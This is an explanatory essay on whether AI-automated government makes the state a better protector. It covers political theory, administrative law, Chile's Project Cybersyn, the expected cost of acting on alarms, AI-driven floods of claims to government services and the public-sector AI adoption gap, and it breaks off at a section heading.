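# Automated Government: Does AI-Speed Coordination Make the State a Better Protector?

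## What is a state supposed to protect people from, and what slows it down?

Automated government is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials have traditionally done, such as reading reports, judging claims, spotting threats and telling other agencies what to do. Governments have used computers for decades, mostly to keep records and apply fixed rules. Some writers and governments now propose letting AI handle most of the steps from first warning to final action. They argue that human officials are too slow to respond to a cyberattack or a fast epidemic, and they expect a faster state to keep its people safer. Whether they are right depends on what a state should protect people from and why it is slow, which are both questions older than computers.

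### Protection and what it costs

The standard justification for the state is that life without one is dangerous. Thomas Hobbes gave the argument its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651), after a decade in which England had fought a civil war, executed its king and abolished the monarchy. Hobbes wrote that people naturally love liberty but accept restraint because they foresee that it will preserve them and give them a more contented life. Promises to leave one another alone aren't enough, because somebody has to punish the people who break them: "Covenants, without the sword, are but words." Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, also quote his statement that subjects owe the sovereign obedience only for as long as the sovereign's power lasts. On Hobbes's terms, then, a government's claim to obedience weakens if threats start to move faster than it can respond.

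The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) makes the same case using the economic concept of negative externalities, the harms people impose on each other simply by living side by side. It argues that technology increases these harms by making each person more powerful, and that a country where they are high tends to get either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

Hobbes thought almost any sovereign was better than civil war, and he left subjects with little defence against their own. A generation later, John Locke made authority conditional. As Chung and Schiff summarise Locke, a government that violates its subjects' natural rights puts itself at war with them and forfeits its legitimacy. This condition is hard to enforce against the people who control the use of force.

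The political scientist Barry Weingast gave this difficulty its best-known modern form: a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) sought a solution in institutions that credibly commit the state to honour economic and political rights. He gave much of the credit in England and the United States to federalism, which splits power between levels of government. A weaker enforcer wouldn't solve the problem because, as a Hoover Institution text on the same dilemma points out, an enforcer who can't compel people isn't credible either. The solution therefore depends on the state's commitment, which isn't credible if one official can quickly break it.

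In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) compared states with protection rackets, in which a local strongman charges merchants for safety from damage that he himself threatens. A legitimate protector supplies a needed shield and has little control over the danger, while a racketeer produces both. Tilly argued that many governments are racketeers in this sense because they provoke or invent foreign threats, and because their own repression and taxation are often the largest threats to their citizens' livelihoods.

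Tilly drew on the economic historian Frederic Lane to separate the cost of protection from tribute. If a prince can hold off enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes, the other 25 million is tribute. Citizens who really owned their government would push down both the costs and the tribute, while a self-interested monarch would increase the tribute.

The essay draws an analogy from European history, and Tilly admitted that he offered "no evidence worthy of the name". More hopefully, Tilly also argues that where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what the rulers could do next.

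These arguments yield a test for any new power that a state acquires. Protection means harm to people prevented or reduced, whoever would have done it, so the state's own harm belongs in the sum:

total harm = harm the state fails to prevent + harm the state does

A state protects people better only if it reduces the total harm they suffer, including harm from the state itself. Suppose a faster police system prevents 100 assaults a year but also causes 40 additional wrongful arrests. Whether people are safer overall depends on how much those arrests harm the people arrested, which crime figures don't record.

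It is hard to weigh the harm a state prevents against the harm it causes. An assault and a wrongful arrest have no common unit, and a single total can hide who is harmed. Tilly observed that a state that favours one class may crush its internal rivals and leave other classes less protected than before. Small chances of very large harm, such as a government using its new tools to stay in power for good, are even harder to weigh. But a rough estimate of the harm an agency causes is better than reporting only the threats it stopped, which treats that harm as zero.

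Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe the balance that keeps both terms low as a narrow corridor, an idea that *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies to AI. Inside the corridor, the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to hold the state in check. A society that leaves the corridor ends up with either a despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates it, or an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern it. The Foundation for American Innovation contrasts Switzerland, which is decentralised and orderly, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order instead.

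In Acemoglu's formal model in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, a self-interested ruler with too much power taxes so heavily that the economy stalls. A ruler with too little power expects no future reward from public goods and so underinvests in them.

Bullock and colleagues argue that the corridor is narrow partly because state and society both keep seeking more power, and partly because new technology shifts the balance between them. AI could let the state see more of what its citizens do, or it could arm private groups faster than the state can respond. The idea of a corridor also covers whether people will still be able to push back next year, which a yearly count of harm leaves out.

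### The response chain

Slowness affects the first term of the sum, the harm a state fails to prevent. To see where the time goes, we can split a government's response into five steps: detect, assess, decide, coordinate and act.

Suppose a solvent leaks into a river above a town. A laboratory technician notices an odd reading, and a toxicologist works out whether the dose is dangerous, and for whom. An official with the legal authority orders the water intake shut. The water company, the hospitals, the schools and the next town downstream all need the same instruction. Then crews close valves and deliver bottled water. Political scientists use the term "state capacity" for a government's ability to gather information, make decisions and carry them out.

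The steps run mostly in sequence, so their delays add up, and speeding up one step saves at most the time that step was taking. If the whole response takes 48 hours and detection accounts for two of them, instant detection still leaves 46, and sometimes the remaining delay is longer. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation in which a tax department adopted a model for finding fraudulent firms. The model identified such firms correctly, and inspectors confirmed on site that they did not exist. The department then followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

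### Why each step takes time

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who studied how organisations decide, traced much of this to "bounded rationality". People have limited attention, information and time, so they cannot examine every option or foresee every consequence. Instead they "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) builds on Simon to explain why government agencies look the way they do. It treats their people, rules and technology as a kind of cognitive infrastructure, the equipment a government uses to think.

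Agencies get round the limits of one mind by dividing the work. A scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who models how particles spread through the air need not know the law, because the agency's lawyers do. This works, but it takes time, because scientists, economists, lawyers and managers have to explain their work to each other through meetings and memos. Managers must also check that subordinates are pursuing the agency's goals and not their own, so documents travel up the hierarchy for clearance and back down. Managers can check less of the work when their subordinates are more expert.

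Outsiders face the same problem with fewer resources. Judges have small staffs and no training in air chemistry, and members of Congress have hundreds of subjects to follow. Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how well such people can understand what the state does, and describes the history of American administrative law as a series of attempts to preserve it.

In 1871 a train ran into another at Revere station near Boston and killed 29 passengers, and an investigation found that the railway company "had broken no existing law". States, and then Congress in 1887, set up or strengthened expert commissions to deal with an industry that courts and legislatures could not follow. Judges who could not tell whether a freight rate was right checked instead whether the commission had kept a record, heard the parties and given reasons. Later generations added requirements for public comment, disclosure,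 environmental review and cost-benefit analysis, and rarely removed any.

The process can be very slow. In 2024 the EPA lowered its main annual limit on fine particles, the soot and dust small enough to travel deep into the lungs, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9. According to Caputo, changing that one number took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. The law requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the EPA's statement ran to 200 pages.

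There is still disagreement about how typical this is. Legal scholars were already arguing in 2012 over whether procedure slows American rulemaking in general, and Caputo sides with those who think it does.

Some of the three years is useful, because a delay works as a check when someone outside the agency can use it to catch an error or an abuse. During the comment period, people can tell the agency things it doesn't know before the rule binds them, and a court can later test the agency's written reasons. But the time spent sorting through hundreds of thousands of near-identical form letters, or having lawyers add pages purely to survive a lawsuit, protects almost nobody.

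The same procedure often both checks the government and creates waste. Caputo describes well-funded challengers who flood the record with studies to create grounds for litigation, using openness that is meant to benefit everyone. The agency listens to a construction company that will sue over a clean-air rule, rather than to the asthmatic children who will breathe the air. Delay also harms people. For three years, Americans breathed air under a limit that the EPA later judged too lax.

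Some of the slowness is built into constitutions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an essay on dividing power in the age of AI, treats the American separation of powers, federalism and individual rights as a design in which liberty and power check each other. The American Interest's *Do Defective Institutions Explain the Gap* (2006) describes US institutions as deliberately restraining strong government, but adds that they have not stopped the country from acting decisively in national crises. That is some evidence that a state can be slow by default and fast when it must. This arrangement probably depends on crises being rare, though, because if attacks arrive every hour, emergency action becomes the normal way of governing.

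### Discretion, machine speed and the official in between

The people who apply a law also have some discretion to judge how it fits the case in front of them. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the rolling stop, when a driver slows at an empty junction without fully stopping. It is illegal, but police officers can let it go. When Tesla's driving software did the same thing, a recall followed in 2022, which held the software to a standard that would seem draconian if the police applied it to human drivers. Discretion can allow favouritism and prejudice as well as common sense. It takes time either way, and software that enforces every rule to the letter saves that time but removes the judgement.

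How much judgement a government should hand over depends on the kind of AI. Bullock and colleagues draw on an older scheme that sorts government AI by how much discretion it needs: systems that produce or simplify data, systems that support a human decision, and systems that decide alone. Under that scheme, only clear, repetitive and fairly simple decisions are suitable for a system to make alone.

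AI agents do not fit easily into the scheme. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers questions. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent does a policy analyst's job by sending out separate sub-agents to review licensing rules, check case law, and contact outsiders for data. It then merges the results into a recommendation for a human administrator to approve or reject.

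That last step is one of three possible arrangements. Under human approval, a person must agree to each action before it happens. Under human supervision, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the system acts without human approval or supervision.

The difference between approving each action and supervising a system matters most at machine speed, when actions take seconds or less and a person can't review each step. An official who spends one minute on each case can approve 480 in an eight-hour day. If a system proposes 10,000 a day, the agency needs 21 officials doing nothing else, or one who spends less than three seconds on each case, which is too short for a real review. Supervision scales better because one person can watch many actions, but a supervisor who takes ten seconds to notice a problem can't prevent damage that happens in two.

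A government can use different arrangements for different steps in the chain. In the case of the poisoned river, software could monitor the sensors all night unsupervised, while an official could still handle shutting off a town's water.

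## How would AI let a government detect, decide and coordinate faster?

The case for automated government starts from Simon's bounded rationality. If limited minds make agencies slow, a technology that reads and writes cheaply should shorten every step that consists of reading and writing. Earlier office technology did only part of this. In the 1930s the US Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months, but people still had to make sense of what such large programmes were doing. Caputo argues that general-purpose AI can also work on the complexity itself, by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions a conclusion depends on.

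Bullock and colleagues take the argument to its limit by considering artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They argue that such a system would cost less than an official, handle far more cases and do better work, so good government would "essentially demand" widespread automation. The argument has moral force wherever people die because of delay. If a health ministry takes a week to read reports that a machine could read in a minute, it accepts a week of avoidable infections, however good its officials are.

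The consulting firm Deloitte promotes a similar idea, which it calls "government as a cognitive system". Governments would detect risks early, simulate their options before choosing one, and "orchestrate" many agencies in real time. Deloitte sells advice to governments, so this is a sales pitch, but it covers most of the response chain. AI would change some steps in that chain much more than others.

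### Detecting and assessing

Governments can only regulate what they can measure, so they register births and deaths and require companies to file accounts. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean how well a state can see and understand society this way. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to increase legibility sharply, mainly by making monitoring cheap. Police usually review camera footage after someone reports a crime. A model that interprets video could watch every feed continuously and raise the alarm while the crime is still happening.

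When monitoring gets cheaper, governments are likely to do more of it. They can enforce existing rules more strictly, down to infractions that officers used to overlook, and monitor things that nobody monitored before. A town with a cheap sensor on every stretch of river finds the solvent sooner. Cheaper monitoring also lets the state watch a great many people who have done nothing dangerous.

Some of the gains in speed are large. Deloitte cites Japanese models, trained on thousands of simulated tsunamis, that estimate a wave's height and its impact on the coast in seconds rather than minutes. Those minutes matter when a wave may reach the shore within the hour. Saving minutes matters much less for another of Deloitte's examples, a New York prototype that uses smartphone sensors in subway cars to detect damaged track by sound, because most track defects develop slowly.

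People who don't want the state to see them will have AI too. Bullock and colleagues foresee a "legibility arms race", in which AI helps people set up intricate financial structures and synthetic identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users generate more activity than a government can follow. Electronic money has already exposed trade that cash had hidden, in India for example, but cryptocurrencies have also given money launderers new options. Better detection is therefore more likely to last against tsunamis and other threats that don't adapt than against fraudsters, who can learn to avoid it.

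AI's advantage in reading helps most directly with assessment. In the poisoned river case, a system could simultaneously search the research on the solvent, model its spread downstream and estimate how many people would drink it, while a toxicologist would do these one after another. An agency can also use simulation to see how its plans would affect another agency. Singapore has built a shared digital model of its buildings, transport and utilities, so officials can see how a new drainage scheme would affect the roads before construction starts.

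AI can't supply facts that nobody has. If no one has studied how the solvent affects infants, a system that reads every paper in a minute can quickly establish that the research is missing, but it can't fill the gap.

### Three kinds of decision

How much AI can speed up a decision depends on the kind of decision. Caputo divides agencies' work into routine adjudication, technical rulemaking and value-laden trade-offs.

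In routine adjudication, officials use fairly fixed criteria to decide, for example, whether an applicant's illness meets the legal definition of a disability or whether a builder qualifies for a permit. They have little discretion, and the main difficulty is the number of cases. Caputo expects AI to help most here, with systems that match facts to criteria, pass unusual cases to a person and write each applicant an individual explanation. Courts can hear only a fraction of these cases on appeal, but an agency that makes millions of similar decisions can have people decide a random sample again to estimate how often the system is wrong, and for which applicants.

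Even in these favourable cases, ease of automation can distort what a government does. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, fully automated how it opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. According to Bullock and colleagues, the software targets these people because their tax returns are simple enough for it to process. They say this partly explains why the agency audits claimants at such a high rate, which disproportionately affects Black single mothers. They hope more capable AI will also handle the complicated returns of the rich. It probably could, but the agency would still have to choose to audit them.

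In technical rulemaking, an agency combines science, economics and policy judgement into a rule for everyone, such as the limit on fine particles. AI can reduce the work of producing and checking the record behind the rule, though it can't settle disputed scientific questions. An agency that receives 700,000 comments could use software to group them by issue, then answer each objection once. Caputo also suggests a chatbot that explains a proposed rule to the people it affects, citing the agency's evidence, and helps them write comments in terms the agency has to address. These tools would save a lot of staff time but less calendar time, because a comment period has to last long enough for people to notice the proposed rule.

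Value-laden trade-offs are choices on which reasonable people disagree even when they agree on the facts, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, or how much privacy to give up for security. Caputo thinks AI is most dangerous in these choices because of "values laundering", in which a political choice passes for a neutral calculation. He would have AI show the options and who gains and loses under each, but leave the choice to democratic institutions.

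Emergencies are full of such choices, which is a problem for the argument from speed. Closing the town's water intake protects people from the solvent, but it may also leave the hospital short of water. The town council can decide in advance, when there is time to debate, how much solvent justifies a closure. A system then only has to compare a reading with that threshold, so the trade-off becomes routine adjudication. The drawback is that the council may not have foreseen the emergency at hand when it set the rule.

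In routine adjudication, someone has to decide how many eligible applicants the system may wrongly refuse for each ineligible one it stops. A programmer who sets that threshold is making a policy decision, probably without knowing it.

### Coordinating with artificial bureaucrats

Bullock and colleagues think AI agents could take over many of the explanations and clearances that slow coordination. These agents, which they call "artificial bureaucrats", fill a whole role in an organisation and exercise judgement across many tasks. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to build an agency out of artificial bureaucrats.

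An agency could keep the traditional bureaucracy that the German sociologist Max Weber described, with its defined offices, hierarchy, written records and fixed rules, and put an AI agent in each office. Or it could replace the offices with a single large system that does all the agency's work. The system would copy itself to carry out tasks in parallel, share information among the copies and reroute work as it goes, at what the paper calls "an inhuman speed". In the river example, it would take in the sensor reading, the hospital's water reserves and the next downstream town's plans together, and send out every instruction at once. Agents belonging to different agencies could also exchange information and negotiate over budgets.

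The single system is faster partly because it does without a second opinion. When a lawyer at the EPA reads a scientist's draft, the lawyer may notice something the scientist would not have. Copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is not much more reassuring than the judgment of one. An agency that kept separate AI offices using different models would preserve more of the check. It would have to wait while one agent reviewed another's work, but if that takes minutes instead of weeks, the agency would keep most of the gain in speed.

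Some critics think this picture misunderstands what bureaucracies do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* is scornful of "sweeping visions" in which information technology transforms society, the economy and politics together. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* partly blames such thinking for the rise of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025. It objects that accounts centred on AGI treat bureaucracy as centralised coordination, and draws instead on Simon and on Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who held that much policy comes out of bargaining between groups with different aims. An environment ministry and a transport ministry, for example, often disagree because they answer to different people. A faster channel between them lets them find out sooner that they disagree, but it doesn't settle which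 of them should give way.

### Project Cybersyn

In the early 1970s, Chile tried to build a system to coordinate its national economy in near real time, and had to use part of it in an emergency. Chileans elected the socialist Salvador Allende president in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 of the country's most important industries, and was struggling to manage them. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, wrote for help to Stafford Beer, a British specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

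Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, adapted from the book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), describes the system Beer's team built. The national computer centre could spare time on only one mainframe, so Beer proposed to link it to the factories by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage. Statistical software would analyse production figures daily to distinguish passing anomalies from the start of trends. Officials could then concentrate on the factories in trouble instead of relying on long monthly or yearly reports. The team also worked on an economic simulator for testing policies and an operations room, which the New Statesman compares to *Star Trek*, with buttons built into its seven swivel chairs. Deloitte's plan for governments to sense, simulate and orchestrate from "cognitive operations centers" is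 recognisably the same idea.

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike. *Chile*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, traces the strike to small operators in the remote province of Aisén, most of whom owned one or two trucks and feared that a planned state trucking agency would get first claim on new vehicles and spare parts. Bus drivers, shopkeepers, doctors and nurses joined them. Medina puts more weight on the strike's political purpose, which was to stop the economy and prepare the way for a coup. Americas Quarterly adds that the CIA supported the strike.

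During a strike in Chile, about 50,000 vehicles blocked the streets of Santiago, while the government had about 200 trucks with loyal drivers, as Medina recounts in WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People*. Officials extended the telex network beyond the factories until it ran the length of the country, more than 5,000 kilometres. By Beer's estimate, it carried 2,000 messages a day. From these messages, officials learned where their trucks were, which roads were open and which places most needed fuel and raw materials, and they directed the trucks accordingly. The strike collapsed after 24 days. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive.

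During the strike, people coordinated by typing messages to one another. The forecasting software and the simulator play no part in Medina's account of it. The messages helped because someone who saw a blocked road could quickly tell someone who was sending out a truck.

It is harder to say how much the network protected ordinary Chileans. *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026) used monthly data on 20 industrial sectors to predict how much the loss of trucking would hurt each one, then compared the predictions with what happened. Total industrial output fell by about 9%. Four sectors that the government had designated as priorities beat their predictions by an average of 17 points on the output index. But food and beverages, where the need for coordination was greatest, got no measurable protection from priority status. The sectors that did well tended to have state-owned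 firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak. Edwards shuffled the priority label among the sectors and found that about one shuffle in ten produced a gap as large as the real one, so the gap could be due to luck. The soldiers or the state ownership could also have kept goods moving without telex machines. Still, the pattern resembles that of the American tax audits, in that the system did most where the job was easiest.

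A network also couldn't have fixed many of the government's problems. Flores came to think that even a finished Cybersyn could do nothing about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or the threat of violence. When the opposition organised a second truckers' strike in August 1973, the government used the telex network again to find trucks and open roads. It couldn't stop people from attacking the trucks, and by the middle of the month 20 people were dead. The military overthrew Allende on 11 September.

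Opponents called Cybersyn a new form of government surveillance. Whether or not that was fair, a network that helps an elected government outlast a strike would do the same for a dictatorship, and the strikers might be the people who need protection.

### How much time does instant analysis save?

Cybersyn sped up the passing of messages, which happened to be a large part of the problem during the strike. Often the delay is somewhere else. As an illustration, take a response that lasts ten days, with two days of analysis, five of clearance and three of delivery. AI that makes the analysis instant leaves eight days, a saving of 20%. More generally, if a step takes up a share s of the total time, and AI makes that step k times faster, then

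share of total time saved = s × (1 − 1/k)

A system that analyses ten times faster than people do would therefore shorten the ten-day response by 18%. An infinitely fast one would shorten it by 20%, a difference that people waiting for help would hardly notice. Cutting clearance from five days to one, without speeding up analysis, would shorten the response by 40%. If the agency did both, the response would take about four days, three of them for delivery.

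Most of the possible gain in this example thus comes from faster clearance, the step that contains both the pointless waiting and the useful checks. Speeding up only the analysis can make clearance slower. Suppose managers can clear ten cases a week, and the analysts used to send them ten. If a new system sends 30, the backlog grows by 20 cases a week. After ten weeks, 200 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait 20 weeks for its turn. The managers will be under heavy pressure to skim, or to let the system act by itself on cases that look easy, so the agency could move from human approval to human supervision without anyone deciding that it should.

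Delivery can be sped up too, but this is harder because it takes place in the physical world. In Swedish trials that Deloitte cites, drones carried defibrillators to people with suspected cardiac arrest and arrived on average more than three minutes before the ambulance. But the time saved came from the drones, which a government has to buy and maintain, and a bystander still had to use the defibrillator.

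### When is it worth acting without waiting?

A government could also skip clearance and let the system act on its own alarms. Whether this is wise depends on how often the alarms are true and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose an agency can either act at once on an alarm or wait for a person to check it, and that the check would settle the matter. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the extra loss from waiting when the alarm is true. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting at once is better when

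p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If waiting would do nine times as much damage as a false alarm, the agency should act on any alarm with more than a one in ten chance of being true.

When real threats are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms, so this standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose one event in 10,000 is a real threat, and the system catches 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Out of 10,000 events, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and almost certainly the real one. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being true, so acting at once is worthwhile only if L is more than about 100 times C.

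Some threats meet that condition. A town may lose a morning's work to a false tsunami warning, but thousands of people may die if a real warning comes late. C still rises with repeated false alarms, because people who have evacuated needlessly many times may stay at home the next time. Stopping a family's benefits on suspicion of fraud is very different, because a false alarm may leave them unable to pay the rent, while waiting a week to check costs the treasury very little.

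Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change these odds, but if the system wrongly flagged one harmless event in 10,000 instead of one in 100, about half its alarms would be true. L would then only have to be about as large as C. A second check as accurate as the first has nearly the same effect if its mistakes are independent, so even a few seconds of checking can be very valuable. Running the same model twice on the same data would mostly repeat the first mistake, which is another reason to be wary of an agency made up of copies of one system.

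The agency can also start with a less disruptive action. If the town has a day's water in its tanks, closing the intake for an hour does almost no harm and gives the technician time to repeat the test. Software could reasonably close the intake without asking anyone. Wrongly telling 50,000 people not to drink from their taps would do more harm, so an official could make that decision an hour later with better evidence.

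This assumes that the agency counts C honestly. The people who suffer from a false alarm are mostly outside the agency, while newspapers and legislators will blame the agency for a threat it missed. Officials who want to avoid that blame will set the threshold too low, and a faster system will let them repeat that mistake more often.

### Broughel's objection

Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, thinks the optimists have left out incentives of this kind. Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, was responding to an essay in which Caputo defined bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and argued that AI could improve all four. In economists' terms, Broughel replies, Caputo has modelled the production function (what an agency can produce with its resources) but not the objective functions (what the people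 involved are trying to achieve). If officials mostly shape their decisions outside the public process and treat it as a formality, better tools will give them better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

Broughel's main example is the comment period. A detailed, expert comment used to take knowledge and often a lawyer's time, so it suggested that the writer had something at stake and something worth saying. AI can produce such comments at almost no cost. Fake comments were common in at least one case before generative AI. The New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet regulations were fabricated.

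Once officials can't tell informed comments from manufactured ones, they may discount them all, and informed people will stop commenting. Broughel compares this to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay for one, so the owners of good cars withdraw. This is a serious problem for Caputo's commenting chatbot, because it would help everyone sound like an expert, not only a nurse with a real objection.

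The comment process currently has some effect. Broughel cites a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Almost all of the 52 programme offices surveyed said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Agencies have an interest in saying so, but if it is even partly true, the process has value that AI could destroy.

In a note before Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI well, and suggests that AI itself might create those incentives. Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly, and officials who expect competent scrutiny have more reason to get those decisions right. Caputo also concedes that more capable government may not be more accountable, and that the law will probably have to change.

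The reply is only partly convincing, because it assumes that the record contains the real reasons. An AI may well find a bad inference in an agency's 200-page justification, but it won't find an unrecorded phone call that decided the matter. Oversight is much stronger when overseers can measure results. They can estimate the error rate in benefit decisions from a random sample, whatever reasons the agency gives, and they soon learn whether a flood warning was right. But an air-quality rule affects death rates over decades, and those rates have many other causes, so an agency can spend a long time producing more persuasive documents more quickly without anyone being able to show that the air is safer.

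## What happens if the state stays slow while everyone else speeds up?

Broughel objects to what officials would do with better tools. But citizens, companies and criminals are getting the same tools, and a government that declines them still has to deal with people who use them. Several writers conclude that leaving the state as it is would also be dangerous. The dangers they describe range from courts that can't keep up with incoming filings to inventions that would let one person destroy a city.

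### The absent Leviathan

Bullock and colleagues consider what might happen if AGI spread faster among individuals and private groups than within government. Its agencies would fail to keep up with the volume and complexity of what they oversee, and malicious groups would find it easier to manipulate elections or organise an insurgency. The government would gradually lose its legitimacy, without anyone having to overthrow it. This is their version of the absent Leviathan. Because it depends on relative speed, it could happen even if the government got no worse at its job.

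One of the co-authors, Samuel Hammond, had already described such a future in 2023 for the Foundation for American Innovation, assuming that the US government changes little or not at all. He starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding information, striking bargains and enforcing them. When a technology lowers these costs, private organisations can take over work that used to need a public body. The precedent is ride-hailing in New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the job of keeping riders safe passed from a public commission to the companies' rating systems.

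In Hammond's timeline, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s, so disputes move to private arbitrators whose AI judges rule in an afternoon. Tax audits collapse because AI accountants make everyone's returns more complicated. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods combine drones and hundreds of doorbell cameras into private surveillance networks. After 2040, cities become company towns with checkpoints, and roving militias threaten the people outside. Hammond calls this the "techno-feudalist" path and presents it as informed speculation.

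People inside the walls might be well protected, because companies have reputations to keep and contracts to honour, and customers can leave. But Hammond also counts it as an advantage that companies don't have to respect people's rights as governments must. Nobody in the scenario is responsible for those who can't pay. A company that controls both the guards and the gate could become one of Tilly's racketeers, since the right to leave is little help to someone with nowhere safe to go.

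The step from replacing a service to replacing the state seems the weakest part of the scenario. Uber displaced a licensing system, but it still relies on public roads, police and courts. Private arbitration also needs someone to make the loser pay. Hammond also cites airports as an example of privately run security, but federal officers do the screening at most American airports.

In the near term, it is more likely that private bodies will do more of the work while the state remains the enforcer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that competing private bodies oversee advanced AI, partly because government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, though it accepts that agencies could improve.

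### A surge of requests

Hammond also expected some agencies to suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks" in the early 2030s, with too much traffic to function. A milder version has probably already begun. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026; this is Lewis Hammond, of the Cooperative AI Foundation) lists 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions. It defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service.

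A language model with web search proposed 2,288 government services in 12 countries as possible cases, and a person reviewed the results. A service counted only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was some evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of cases, a chatbot wrote the text and a person submitted it.

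This is decent evidence of an effect but poor evidence of its size. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the volume starts rising before ChatGPT came out. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims, but they argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. Those mistakes might not be independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own management. On the other hand, the method misses any surge that nobody has publicly linked to AI.

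Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, are among the more serious cases. Some of them saw their caseload rise 55% in 2025, which they attribute largely to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. If a court had only just been keeping up and continued to work at the same pace, it would end such a year with a backlog of more than six months' work.

Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. But if the success rate has held steady, 55% more claims means about 55% more people winning money that the state wrongly refused them. There used to be fewer claims partly because some people gave up. Governments sometimes rely on people giving up. The British benefits ministry, for example, bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past.

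Schmitz and colleagues describe four kinds of response, which differ in how soon they work and whom they hurt:

| Response | Examples | How soon | Cost to fair access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make requests harder | Fees, in-person appointments, limits per person | Quickly | Deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most |
| Make requests less rewarding | Lower payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed claims | Usually after new legislation | Takes help away from people who now qualify |
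| Redesign the service | Structured forms, digital identity, payments without an application | Often years | Low, and access may improve |
| Process requests with AI | Sorting, correspondence, routine decisions | Simple tools soon, more where the law allows | Risk of biased or unexplained decisions |

Governments had made it harder to make requests in 14 of the cases and had introduced AI tools in 21. Most of these tools handled a single step, such as spotting fake medical certificates. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used IP addresses to block some comments on energy policy. These measures seem to work, and Schmitz and colleagues think that "acute operational collapse appears unlikely".

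This counts against the most dramatic part of Samuel Hammond's scenario. The more likely harm is that a government under pressure keeps running by making itself harder to reach. A fee would stop people from using chatbots to file a thousand complaints, but it would also stop a tenant who has a valid complaint and can't pay. Limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent someone from sending a 4,000-page letter, though a page limit would if the law allowed one.

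### The adoption gap

If the public can produce requests with AI, a government could respond by adopting AI just as fast. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argued that the US government was falling behind. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since accelerated but remained concentrated in a few large agencies.

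Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better. A government that always trails by the same amount of time also falls further behind in capability if AI improves faster than linearly. Suppose capability doubles every year and the government is two years late. When companies have 4 units, the government has 1, and a year later they have 8 and 2. The difference has grown from 3 to 6, although the government still has a quarter of what companies have. Whether this matters depends on the task. A tax office may need to match the accountants it audits, but two-year-old AI may be good enough for an office that issues fishing licences.

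Vaintrob worries most about the first kind of task. AI companies could take increasingly consequential actions that regulators don't understand, and groups that use AI well could turn their profits into political influence. The gap can also open inside the government, if a few agencies have capable systems and the bodies that oversee those agencies don't. So faster adoption on average wouldn't necessarily help if auditors and legislators were left out.

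### The vulnerable world hypothesis

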